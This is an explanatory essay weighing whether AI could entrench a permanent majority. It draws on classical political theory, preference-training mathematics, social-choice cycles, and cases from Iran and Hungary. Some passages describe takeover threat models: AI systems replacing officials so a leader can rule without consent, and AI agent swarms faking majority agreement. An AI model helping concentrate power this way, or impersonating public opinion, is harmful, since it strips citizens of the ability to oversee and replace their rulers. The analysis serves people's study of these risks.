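# Are fears of permanent AI-backed majority rule overstated?

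## What is the fear of permanent AI-backed majority rule?

The fear of permanent AI-backed majority rule is that one majority will keep control of a society with the help of artificial intelligence, and people who disagree will never again have a realistic chance to change the rules. It combines an old subject in political thought, the power of majorities over minorities, with a recent one, how companies train AI systems to give people what they like. The fear has two versions. In the default version, widely used AI systems lean toward majority views, while dissent stays legal and possible. In the enforcement version, a government uses AI to detect, punish or prevent dissent on the majority's behalf.

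In the feared scenario, 55 percent of a country's adults agree on religion, schooling and immigration. Nearly everyone uses an AI assistant, and the companies behind the assistants have tuned them to give the answers that most people approve of. The assistants plan lessons, summarise the news, draft bills and sort job applications, and in each task they slightly favour the majority's views. A few elections later, the winning coalition hands policing, tax inspection and broadcast licensing to AI systems that follow its instructions, replacing the officials who used to stall bad laws. Children grow up without ever meeting a confident defence of another view, and the same side keeps winning elections.

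The fear is that AI could make a majority's rule permanent, even if no one intends harm. A company that asks people what they prefer and then supplies it seems to be acting democratically, and each step toward permanent rule could be popular. Past majorities broke up because their members quarrelled, lost interest, depended on reluctant officials and eventually died. AI might weaken all of those limits at about the same time. The fear is also worth taking seriously because voters could not repair the damage the way they can after an ordinary bad government. The argument depends on several assumptions all being true, and some are much weaker than others.

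Majority tyranny means that a majority uses its power to override a minority's basic rights or interests, not merely that it outvotes the minority. A permanent majority is a group or coalition that stays in control and that rival majorities can no longer replace. A persistent minority is a group that loses nearly every vote that matters to it, however often the votes take place.

### Three older accounts of majority power

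James Madison wrote *The Federalist 10* (1787) in support of the proposed United States Constitution. In it he discussed the danger of faction, by which he meant a group, large or small, whose shared passion or interest runs against other citizens' rights or the lasting good of the community. Small factions worried him little because everyone else could vote them down, but a majority faction could control a popular government. His example was a law on private debts, where creditors and debtors in effect judge their own case and the larger party wins. He did not expect morality or religion to restrain such a group, and thought both lost force as its numbers grew.

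Madison dismissed as "impracticable" the idea of curing faction by giving everyone the same opinions, because people who are free to think will form different ones. He argued that a large republic has so many trades, sects and regions that an oppressive majority seldom forms. If one does, its members are spread so widely that they have trouble discovering their own strength and acting together. For example, a craze for cancelling debts might sweep one state without reaching the whole Union.

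Someone who holds the AI fear can answer that assistants giving similar replies to a hundred million people would make their opinions more alike without taking away anyone's liberty, and that modern communications already let members of a majority find one another. But radio, television and national parties made it easy for majorities to organise before AI, and many large democracies kept changing their governments.

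Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote *Democracy in America* (1835) after a journey through the United States, was alarmed by the majority's power there. A person wronged by the majority, he wrote, had nobody to appeal to, because the legislature, the executive, the jury and in some states even the judges all answered to it. He thought the majority's power had a worse effect on speech than on law. Once the majority had settled a question, discussion stopped. A writer who continued to dissent kept his life and property but lost his career, and friends who privately agreed with him fell silent. This is quite close to the default version of the AI fear, in which dissent fades even though nobody forbids it.

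Tocqueville nevertheless found limits on majority power. American parties accepted majority rule because each hoped to hold the majority later. He saw, however, that a group such as an aristocracy cannot share this hope, because it cannot win people over without giving up what is in dispute. Majorities were also forgetful. He described how the public campaigned for humane new prisons but lost sight of the old ones, where conditions sank to something like those of the Middle Ages.

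The third brake was a shortage of tools. Tocqueville wrote that the majority in America was "still destitute of the more perfect instruments of tyranny". The central government had to rely on town and county officers to carry out its decisions but could not continually direct them, and he compared them to hidden breakwaters. Lawyers, attached to precedent and procedure, slowed things further. He warned that a democratic republic that inherited a centralised administration would become a despotism worse than any monarchy in Europe. The enforcement version is roughly this warning with software in place of clerks. A system that can read every file and follow up every case does not neglect the old prisons or need a county sheriff's cooperation.

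When John Stuart Mill published *On Liberty* in 1859, "the tyranny of the majority" was already a stock phrase in political writing. Mill added that society can tyrannise without officials, through custom and disapproval, and that this pressure leaves people fewer ways to escape. He also denied that truth always wins in the end. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was put down each time. Christianity survived in the Roman Empire, he argued, because persecutions were short and separated by long gaps. Mill thought truth's only advantage is that people keep rediscovering a suppressed idea until one of its reappearances falls in a favourable period. To suppress an idea permanently, a majority would therefore have to catch every rediscovery. The enforcement version of the fear amounts to a claim that AI could close the gaps that persecutors used to leave.

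Mill had less faith in ordinary politics than Madison did. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that societies improve only while some rival opposes the strongest power. The mass of the people can oppose a king, but in a democracy they are the strongest power, and dissenters have no other power to support them. His remedy was Thomas Hare's scheme of proportional representation, which would give each sizeable minority its own members of parliament. The majority could still outvote these members every time, but it would have to face them in parliament and answer their arguments. Mill was chiefly concerned with the educated minority, whereas people now worry about religious, ethnic or political minorities.

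### How an AI system gets its values

Today's AI assistants are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. After this training, a model can produce almost any opinion that people have written down. Developers then narrow that range, mainly through preference training and written rules.

Preference training adjusts a model to produce the answers that human raters, or a model standing in for them, prefer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys how it works. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build a reward model, a program that gives any answer a single score. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

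The single number is harmless when raters agree, but when they disagree about values, the usual method of producing it treats the conflict as noise around one correct answer. Halpern and colleagues show that in an idealised setting with unlimited comparisons, this method ranks answers as the Borda count would. Under that eighteenth-century voting rule, an answer does well if raters tend to prefer it to an alternative drawn at random. Many developers, however, first reduce each comparison to its majority verdict and discard the dissenting votes. This produces a different rule, named after Copeland, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins.

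The two can differ widely. Suppose 55 out of 100 raters rank answer A first, B second and C last, while the other 45 rank B first, C second and A last.

| Answer | Average share of raters preferring it to another answer | Head-to-head contests won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 2 |
| B | 72.5% | 1 |
| C | 22.5% | 0 |

The Borda count picks B, which nobody ranks last, while the Copeland rule picks A, which the 55 rank first and everyone else ranks last. The raters and their opinions are the same in both cases, so whether the minority gets a tolerable answer depends on a data-processing step that users never see.

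Stronger training can also increase the majority's advantage. Suppose raters split 55 to 45 between two answers that the assistant was equally likely to give before training. The standard formula converts that split into a score gap of about 0.2. With the training strength set at 1, the trained assistant gives the majority's answer 55 percent of the time. At 10, it does so about 88 percent of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in scores into a large shift in what the model produces.

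AI developers also write down how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* separates fixed "root-level" rules from defaults, the behaviors a model follows unless users or application developers override them. The company's post *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command that leaves users and developers in control within set boundaries.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a comparable document in January 2026, *Claude's Constitution*, which acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Its summary, *Claude's new constitution*, lists the parties Claude should help as Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the end users, but not a national majority. The constitution also tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*,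 in the *California Law Review*, treats this passage as the most striking in the document. The rule is directly relevant to the enforcement version of the fear, if models follow it. But the fear concerns a coalition that has won a fair election, which may not look illegitimate.

Written rules do not remove disagreement, because somebody still has to choose the principles and decide which takes priority when two conflict.

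### The complaint about averaging

Some researchers think that this way of training suppresses minority views. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects to calling it democratic. He argues that training toward people's average preferences "effectively erases diversity" because it smooths over legitimate differences between individuals and groups. He blames commercial incentives more than mathematics, since companies need products that are consistent and easy to use, which favors a single coherent set of answers. Other methods can keep disagreement visible, for instance by modelling several evaluators separately instead of averaging them.

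Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, find the same loss at several points in the process. Developers often drop training examples on which raters disagree, which are the ones that would show a conflict of values. Benchmarks then average over everyone, so a model can regularly fail one community and still score high. To illustrate, they gave 91 prompts to four models and judged that only 13.7 percent of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly. That figure is weak evidence about minorities in particular, because the prompts were synthetic and mixed disagreement between groups with two other problems, clashing goals and missing information.

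The complaint also combines the charge that the majority's view wins with the charge that everybody gets a bland middle that belongs to no one. Much of what these researchers describe fits the second charge better. Bao and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT's cultural profile matched no real population. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours answers that no group strongly objects to, and that critics have long faulted it for rewarding blandness. A bland middle can still hurt a minority with distinctive views, but it is not majority tyranny, and the majority loses something too. The majority in the training data is also not the same as a majority of citizens, since the comparisons come from a small group of raters.

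### Lock-in, and who fears what

Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become extremely hard to change for a very long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could make it possible because AI systems might stay loyal to a regime when human supporters could waver, and the regime could copy a loyal system exactly, much as scriptures and constitutions pass unchanged between generations. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a subtler kind. In their mathematical model, each person has an assistant that builds a picture of that person's past values, which then pulls their current values slightly toward it. If the pull is strong and the picture is slow to update, people adapt late when circumstances change. The model assumes this pull, so it doesn't show how strong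 the pull is in practice.

The scenario at the start of this section joins worries that these writers raise separately. Madison, Tocqueville and Mill feared majorities but wrote before automated administration existed. LaCroix, and Bao and colleagues, are concerned with whose values a product reflects, which is the default version without the permanence. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe permanent rule and the machinery for it, but they expect dictators, coup plotters and dominant companies or countries to use that machinery. Loyal automated police matter in their account because they let a ruler do without broad support. This fits majority rule rather badly, because a government that no longer needs the majority has little reason to keep serving it. The enforcement version may therefore describe how rule that begins with a majority's consent becomes rule by a few.

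People who find the fear overstated argue that majorities often value tolerance, and that many of their members want protection for people they disagree with. They also argue that majorities shift, because a coalition that wins on one issue or in one decade tends to split over the next issue or in the next decade. They say models trained on human preferences drift more toward mild neutrality than toward the winning side. They add that personalization, in which an assistant adapts its answers to each user, and competition among AI companies keep people from all hearing the same thing.

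## What would have to be true for it to happen?

People who think the fear is overstated reject at least one of its assumptions. The default and enforcement versions of the fear rest on different assumptions, so an objection may weaken one version more than the other.

In the default version, a couple who want to teach their children at home might ask an AI assistant for advice. Most people in their country think children belong in school, and the assistant has been trained to give answers that most people like. It lists the drawbacks first, recommends the local school, and helps with a home timetable only when the couple insist. They can ignore the advice or use a rival assistant. The worry is that every such couple will get the same mild discouragement for decades, until few people have met anyone who defends teaching at home.

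Iran already has some of the tools needed for the enforcement version. In March 2025, United Nations investigators described how the state polices its mandatory headscarf law for women, The Journal reported in *Iran increasingly electronically surveils women looking for headscarf violations, UN report warns*. Officials flew drones over public places, and a university in Tehran installed facial recognition software at its gate to find uncovered women. Vetted citizens can also use a government phone app called Nazer to report a woman who has just walked past them, according to UN Geneva's *Iran Fact Finding Mission*.

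The same lean in a model can belong to either version, depending on the circumstances. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) similarly argues that whether an AI's built-in values coerce people depends on background conditions, and that the main coercer is whoever set the values. The couple's assistant only nags them. If the education ministry used it to grant or refuse permits for home teaching, its lean toward schools would have the force of law.

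### The six assumptions

Written out in full, the argument for permanent AI-backed majority rule has six assumptions.

1. A stable majority exists on the matters at stake. The same people must agree on many issues and go on agreeing. Suppose 55 percent of adults back the government on religion, 55 percent on schooling and 55 percent on immigration. If the three opinions were unrelated, only about 17 percent would hold all three.
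2. The majority wants to silence its opponents, not only outvote them. A coalition that wins every vote on taxes but leaves the losers free to campaign for repeal does not meet this condition.
3. The majority's will reaches AI systems. In the default version it would have to pass through preference training and written rules. In the enforcement version it would pass through a government's instructions to the systems it runs.
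4. It reaches all the systems that matter. A single good dissenting assistant might be enough to keep an unpopular opinion in circulation. The business market, at least, is concentrated: *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a figure of 88 percent for the share that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces.
5. AI can replace the human cooperation that rulers have needed. "Even dictators rely on others", as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) puts it, because soldiers, civil servants and workers can all refuse. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks AI could remove that limit, but only with systems far more capable than those of April 2025.
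6. The arrangement survives changes of opinion, generation and technology, and pressure from outside. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) lists what has brought governments down in the past: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, inventions that favoured new values, and rebellion from within. It argues that advanced AI could neutralise each of them, while stressing that this is mostly a claim about what is feasible and not about what is likely.

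| Assumption | Does the default version need it? | Does the enforcement version need it? | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stable majority | Yes | Yes, unless a claimed majority will do | Do majorities hold together, or do they shift and cycle?; Why do some majorities last? |
| 2. Wish to silence opponents | No | Yes | Do majorities protect people they dislike?; What do members of the public ask for when they help write rules for AI? |
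| 3. Its will reaches AI | Yes, in the training and rules of assistants | Yes, in systems the state runs | Do models trained on people's preferences take the majority's side?; How easily can a model's neutrality be changed? |
| 4. All the systems that matter | Yes: assistants, search, teaching tools | Yes: policing, courts, tax, licensing | Do personalization and competing providers keep views diverse? |
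| 5. AI replaces human cooperation | No | Yes | Could AI enforcement make one majority's rule permanent? |
| 6. Survives change | Yes, if the lean is to be permanent | Yes | How much can a majority-leaning default change what people think?; Could AI enforcement make one majority's rule permanent? |

The default version requires less, but it would also entrench the majority less firmly. Judges, police officers and election clerks would still be people, dissent would still be legal, and a new majority could vote the old one out. Only the assistants' influence on opinion could prevent this, and it would have to be strong enough to keep a rival majority from ever forming. So the sixth assumption is harder to meet in the default version than in the enforcement version, where the state can punish people who change their minds.

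### An illustrative sum

The numbers that follow show how assumptions combine. They are not an estimate, because nobody has measured any of the six chances.

If each assumption has a 50 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six are true is 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent. For the default version, which has four assumptions, the chance is 1 in 16, or about 6 percent.

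A well-known forecast made this mistake. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. His win alone doesn't refute the forecast, since a 2 percent chance comes up one time in fifty, but Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, found a flaw that did not depend on the result. All 17 original candidates faced similar hurdles, so the same method would give each of them about 2 percent, although one of them had to win. They traced the error mainly to dependence between the stages, since a candidate who passes one is more likely to pass the next.

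The correct method is to estimate the chance of each assumption given that the earlier ones are true. A majority that controls the government and wants to silence its opponents will probably manage to instruct the government's AI systems, so the third assumption nearly follows from the first two. If those systems cover everything important and have replaced the officials who might refuse, the arrangement also has a good chance of surviving. If those two assumptions each have a 90 percent chance and the other four each have a 50 percent chance, the combined chance is about 5 percent, three times the first answer.

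Dependence between the assumptions can also lower the result. A majority that expects to win every election has less reason to silence anyone. If the second assumption had a 20 percent chance of being true given the first, and the other five stayed at 50 percent, the result would be about 0.6 percent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the error in Silver's forecast the "multiple-stage fallacy". He says people ignore dependence between stages, forget that an outcome may have several routes, and avoid very high or very low probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look improbable by adding stages. He also thinks people rarely adjust their estimates enough when they merely imagine that an unlikely stage has come true. Jeff Kaufman, whose figures on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky had ridiculed, replied that he had used conditional probabilities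 throughout and wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Kaufman's objection is fair, because multiplying the probabilities is sound if the probabilities themselves are.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by Joseph Carlsmith, offers a careful precedent from the study of AI risk. It examines the danger that AI systems pursuing power for themselves will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith gave his six premises, each conditional on the ones before, chances of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent. By May 2022 he had raised his overall figure to more than 10 percent. He asked readers to hold the numbers lightly and noted that the product was a lower bound, because the catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. He also had a doubt that applies equally to permanent majority rule. The scenario was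 "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

### Why separate routes raise the total

In a 1974 passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Daniel Kahneman reported that people tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. A vivid story with six steps can therefore seem likelier than it is, while less vivid alternatives get too little attention.

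Alternative routes matter because any one of them could produce permanent rule. Two independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a total of nearly 10 percent, since the chance that both fail is 95 percent of 95 percent, or 90.25 percent. Four such routes would give about 18.5 percent. At least three routes are plausible: assistants slowly persuade everyone, an elected majority uses AI to suppress dissent, or a faction without a majority does so. These routes aren't independent, since a breakthrough in AI or a merger of the leading companies might help all three. When routes tend to succeed or fail together, the total is smaller than this calculation gives, though never smaller than the chance of the most likely route. A pessimist who keeps adding routes at a generous 5 percent each makes Silver's mistake in reverse and gets an estimate that is too high.

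The list of six assumptions may also be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) notes that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so a complete estimate has to include the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. In its example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the risk rises to just over one in a million. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the six assumptions misdescribe how permanent rule would come about, and a 10 percent chance of permanent rule in that case. The estimate for permanent rule then rises from 1.6 percent to a little over 3 percent.

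Time has a similar effect. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will probably enter one eventually. At one in a thousand a year, the chance is about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a millennium. But that argument covers every kind of stable state, including one in which free elections are permanent.

### Does the majority have to be real?

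Iran's government has kept enforcing a rule that most people now appear to reject. *Poll: Most Iranians want secular state and reject forced hijab* (National Secular Society, 2022) reports that the polling group GAMAAN found 74 percent of women and 71 percent of men opposed to compulsory hijab. Researchers writing in The Conversation found that support for an Islamic regime was highest in rural areas, at 35 percent. Polling is difficult in a country that punishes dissent, so the exact figures may be off, but the government's own surveys also found declining support for the rule. The share of the population in favor of charging women who went uncovered fell from about half in 2006 to 39 percent in 2014, according to DW's *Half of Iran wants to drop headscarf laws*.

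So the enforcement version doesn't need the first assumption if a faction controls the machinery and speaks in the majority's name. In the illustrative calculation, dropping that assumption raises the result from 1.6 percent to about 3 percent, but the faction's chance of gaining control would have to be included instead. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives an example of how majority consent could turn into rule by a few. A popular president announces that AI systems will take over work across the executive branch, and demands that they put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it. Once the systems are in place, the president can replace even close allies with them.

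A faction might also make itself look like a majority. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that keep up lasting false identities, plant the same story in unconnected communities and like one another's posts, which creates "an illusion of majority agreement". Schroeder and colleagues think this would work because people are swayed more by what their peers seem to believe than by evidence. Their evidence for effects on real politics is thinner. They cite the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to overcome the limits of human-run campaigns, but they present the political harms as conditional.

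In the default version, a company can claim majority support by consulting the public about how its model should behave, but the result can still reflect the company's choice of participants, questions and voting rule. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes a method for consulting the public this way, warns that without transparency about those choices "the appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative outcomes".

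Hungary shows how much power a party can gain from a plurality of votes without AI, and how it can still lose that power. In 2014 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 45 percent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution at will, as Verfassungsblog's *Legal but not Fair* (2014) explained. Four years later it won 133 seats with 49 percent. Before that election, according to *Explaining Eastern Europe*, the Speaker of parliament had said that another successful term would make many of the party's changes "irreversible". Fidesz won a majority of votes in 2022, with 54 percent. But in April 2026 it fell to 36.7 percent and 52 seats, while Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, took 55.3 percent and 141 seats, by the count in *Breaking the Spell* (2026). The system Orbán had rigged to magnify his own victories now magnified Magyar's, as Scheppele (2026) writes in *How Viktor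 Orbán Loses*.

Magyar had been a loyal member of Orbán's political machine until two years before the election. In *Beating Orbán from the Inside*, Zimelis (2026) sees this as a weakness of every authoritarian project, because insiders can turn against it. AI officials who cannot change sides would reduce that weakness. They would not have prevented Magyar's challenge, though, because he hurt Orbán by running against him. To stop him, Orbán would have had to keep him off the ballot or keep voters from hearing him.

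## Do majorities hold together, or do they shift and cycle?

Permanent majority rule needs a majority that keeps agreeing. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, noticed that a group may have no such majority even when every member holds clear and consistent opinions. Suppose three neighbours must decide what to build on an empty plot.

| Neighbour | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
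|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Library | Clinic |
| Ben | Library | Clinic | Park |
| Cara | Clinic | Park | Library |

Three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Cara, are voting on whether to build a park, a library or a clinic. Ana and Cara prefer the park to the library, Ana and Ben prefer the library to the clinic, and Ben and Cara prefer the clinic to the park. Whatever they build, two of the three would rather have something else. This preference cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of voting, because the option introduced last wins. If they vote on the park and the library first, and then on the winner and the clinic, they get the clinic. If they start with the library and the clinic, they get the park.

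### Three groups and 100 units

Majorities cycle easily when people vote on how to divide money. Suppose farmers, miners and fishers are equally numerous, each group wants as much as it can get, and a majority vote decides how to share 100 units of public money. Any two groups can outvote the third.

| Current division (farmers, miners, fishers) | Proposal that beats it | Who votes for the proposal |
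|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 0) | (60, 0, 40) | Farmers and fishers |
| (60, 0, 40) | (0, 40, 60) | Miners and fishers |
| (0, 40, 60) | (50, 50, 0) | Farmers and miners |

Every other division can also be outvoted, because some group always has money that the other two can vote to take and share. Even with an equal split, the farmers and miners can take the fishers' third and have 50 each.

The farmers and miners will struggle to rule together for good, because the fishers have nothing and can offer the farmers more than 50 while still coming out ahead. The oppressive majority that Madison feared forms easily here, but the group it excludes can always break it up by offering one of its members a better deal.

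The bidding depends on conditions that are often missing in politics. The groups must be competing for something they can divide, such as money, and an official religion can't be divided that way. The farmers must be willing to deal with the fishers, and the fishers must still have the right to make offers and vote. *Complexities of Majority Voting* also distinguishes a majority fixed by race, religion or class from a majority of opinion, which is whichever people happen to agree on a particular question. Only a majority of opinion is easy to break up by offering some of its members a better deal. Where race or religion settles how people vote, the same minority may lose nearly every time.

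### One issue and several

Duncan Black, a Scottish economist who helped revive Condorcet's paradox in the 1940s, showed that cycles cannot happen if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The favourite of the middle, or median, voter then beats every other option. Suppose three voters are deciding only on the tax rate, and they want 20, 30 and 45 percent. A rate of 30 percent beats any lower rate because the voters who want 30 and 45 prefer it, and it beats any higher rate because the voters who want 20 and 30 prefer it.

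The median voter's allies change from one vote to the next, so this stable middle is not a permanent majority. The political scientist Nicholas Miller proved in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992) that in Black's setting a voter can lose every vote only if more than half the voters want the option at one end of the scale. A majority that wanted a total ban on one faith's worship would be an example.

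When there is more than one issue, the middle position is usually unstable. Richard McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, treated each package of policies as a point on a map and assumed that voters prefer whichever package is closer to their ideal. He proved that a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any package to any other, unless the voters' ideals balance around one central voter. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to a much wider range of preferences.

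Suppose the neighbours vote on public spending and immigration, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Ana's ideal is (30, 30), Ben's is (70, 30) and Cara's is (50, 70). The current policy, (50, 45), is 25 points from each ideal.

| Policy | Distance from Ana | Distance from Ben | Distance from Cara | Who votes for it over the one above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 45) | 25 | 25 | 25 | Starting point |
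| (50, 16) | 24 | 24 | 54 | Ana and Ben |
| (8, 38) | 23 | 63 | 53 | Ana and Cara |
| (98, 84) | 87 | 61 | 50 | Ben and Cara |

Each new policy wins by two votes to one, but after three votes all three neighbours are much further from what they want than when they began. They would now vote unanimously for the original policy, which would complete the cycle.

Someone who leads voters down such a path has to know everyone's preferences, and the voters have to back the option they like better at each step without thinking ahead. A company with detailed profiles of millions of AI users might come closer to knowing those preferences than any committee chair could in 1976. But voters who saw where the path led could vote against the first step.

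Miller (2014) argues in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that people have exaggerated the chaos of majority voting. He uses median lines, which cross the map with no more than half the voters on either side. The smallest circle that touches all of these lines is called the yolk, and it marks the political centre. A policy can beat another only if it is no more than twice the yolk's radius further from the centre. With three neighbours the radius is about 12 points, so each vote can move policy outward by as much as 25. If there were thousands of voters with evenly spread opinions and the radius fell to 1 point, the same journey would take more than thirty votes, with policy jumping back and forth across the map. Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude in *Limits on Agenda Control* that steering votes toward the centre is much easier than steering them away from it.

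Rules of procedure can also stop the cycling. If the neighbours may change only one issue at a time, they settle on the median for each, (50, 30), which no single-issue proposal can beat. A proposal that changed both issues could beat it, so the outcome is stable only because the rules forbid such proposals.

### What Riker, Dahl and Miller concluded

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker concluded from these results that "the will of the majority" may have no fixed content, because a vote's outcome depends on the procedure as well as on what people want. According to *Can Populism Be Defended*, when he called election results "arbitrary" he meant that they cannot reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that they are random. He thought democracy needed a more modest defence, chiefly that voters can remove officials they dislike.

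If Riker is right that there is often no settled majority view, an AI system cannot serve one forever, which weakens the fear of permanent majority rule. But his view also raises a new worry, because a government or company that chooses the questions and their order can get a majority for many different results and then claim a mandate for the one it wanted.

Robert Dahl, another American political scientist, had a different reason to doubt that majorities govern. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) he argued that in practice "minorities rule". Elections and constant competition between parties force leaders to consider many organised groups, and most specific policies come from bargaining among them. This makes tyranny by one large majority less likely, though it doesn't guarantee fair treatment for weak groups. Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019) points out that the minorities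 a political system protects are often the rich and powerful.

In *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), Nicholas Miller turned the instability that worried Riker into an argument for democracy. He observed that writers on democracy had long praised societies whose divisions cut across one another, so that opponents on religion may be allies on taxes. Voting theorists had shown that these same societies are prone to cycles. Miller thought the cycles were part of the reason such democracies last, because people who lose today can hope to assemble a different majority tomorrow, so they keep "playing the game" instead of trying to overthrow it. Grofman and Uhlaner, in *Metapreferences and reasons for stability*, point out that outcomes can be unstable while people's acceptance of the rules is stable.

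The earlier example of 55 percent majorities on religion and schooling shows how today's losers can win. If voters' opinions on the two issues are unrelated, about 30 percent agree with the government on both, 20 percent disagree on both, and 50 percent agree on only one. An opposition that takes the unpopular side on both issues starts with the 20 percent, and it wins if a little over 60 percent of the mixed voters care more about the issue on which they disagree with the government. Anthony Downs, an American economist, called this a coalition of minorities.

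If voters' opinions on the two issues matched perfectly, the same 55 percent would back the government on both and no such coalition could win. Miller calculated that the average voter would get their way equally often whether the opinions matched or were unrelated. But wins would be spread much more evenly if the opinions were unrelated, because the same people always lose when opinions match.

Miller (1992) also proved that when majority preferences cycle, no one wins every vote and no one loses every vote. If one person won every comparison, the majority's ranking would match that person's, and an individual's consistent ranking cannot go in a circle. If one person lost every comparison, the majority's ranking would be the reverse of that person's, which cannot go in a circle either. A true cycle therefore rules out a permanent majority, which would be very reassuring if cycles were common.

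### How often cycles happen

Gerry Mackie's *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory* (2006) traces the reading of voting theory that Riker popularised and the replies to it, including the argument that widespread cycling is good for democracy. Mackie disputes Riker's premise in *Democracy Defended* (2003), arguing that real majority cycles are rare and that voting usually does show what most people want. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates the case.

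For decades there was too little evidence to show how much cycles matter in practice. Researchers can detect a cycle only if they know how each voter ranks several options, and most elections record just a first choice. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed studies covering 265 elections from 1955 to 2010 and concluded that the importance of such cycles was still unsettled. Researchers had found real examples, including one in a Danish poll that asked voters whom they preferred as prime minister (Kurrild-Klitgaard 2001, *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*).

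The largest count to date supports Mackie. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries. An average of about 1,730 respondents per election rated each party or candidate on an 11-point scale, and the researchers used these ratings to work out who would have won every two-way contest. They found no cycle among the parties in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. They found one cycle among the candidates in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for groups it had missed. They also checked all 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates and found cycles in five.

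Their explanation is close to Black's. Voters mostly rate parties by how close the parties are to them on a left-right scale, so few people rank a centrist party last. In the Netherlands in 2017, a cycle among three close competitors would have required many people to rank the left-wing Greens first, the conservative VVD second and the centrist D66 last. Only about 5 percent did. D66 took 12 percent of the vote, yet would have beaten each of its rivals in a two-way contest. This can happen even when opinion isn't strictly one-dimensional. In most of the elections, Barbaro and Kurella needed two or three dimensions to describe how people rated the parties.

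These results apply to choices among a handful of parties or candidates, each offering a fixed package of policies. They don't show that cycles are rare when a legislature divides a budget or combines policies freely, as in McKelvey's theorem and the example of the 100 units. In national elections, though, Miller's argument offers losers little comfort, because the cycles that would give them hope hardly ever occur.

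The absence of cycles doesn't make permanent majorities common, however. Miller proved that with four or more options, a society can have a consistent majority ranking even though no voter is on the winning side of every vote. Majorities also change over time without any cycle. Barbaro and Kurella estimate that the Social Democrats would have beaten every other German party head-to-head in 1998, 2002 and 2005, the Christian Democrats in 2009, 2013 and 2017, and the Social Democrats again in 2021. In Japan, the Liberal Democrats held this position in 1996, the Democratic Party in 2004 and 2007, and the Liberal Democrats again by 2013. These shifts are better evidence against the first assumption than the theory of cycles because they show what voters did over two decades, though they come from countries where the opposition could campaign freely.

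### Cycles in AI training

The reward model in preference training gives each answer a single score. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that such scores can match majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle, and that, ties aside, suitable scores exist whenever there is no cycle. If raters had the neighbours' opinions, the park would need a higher score than the library, the library a higher score than the clinic, and the clinic a higher score than the park, which is impossible.

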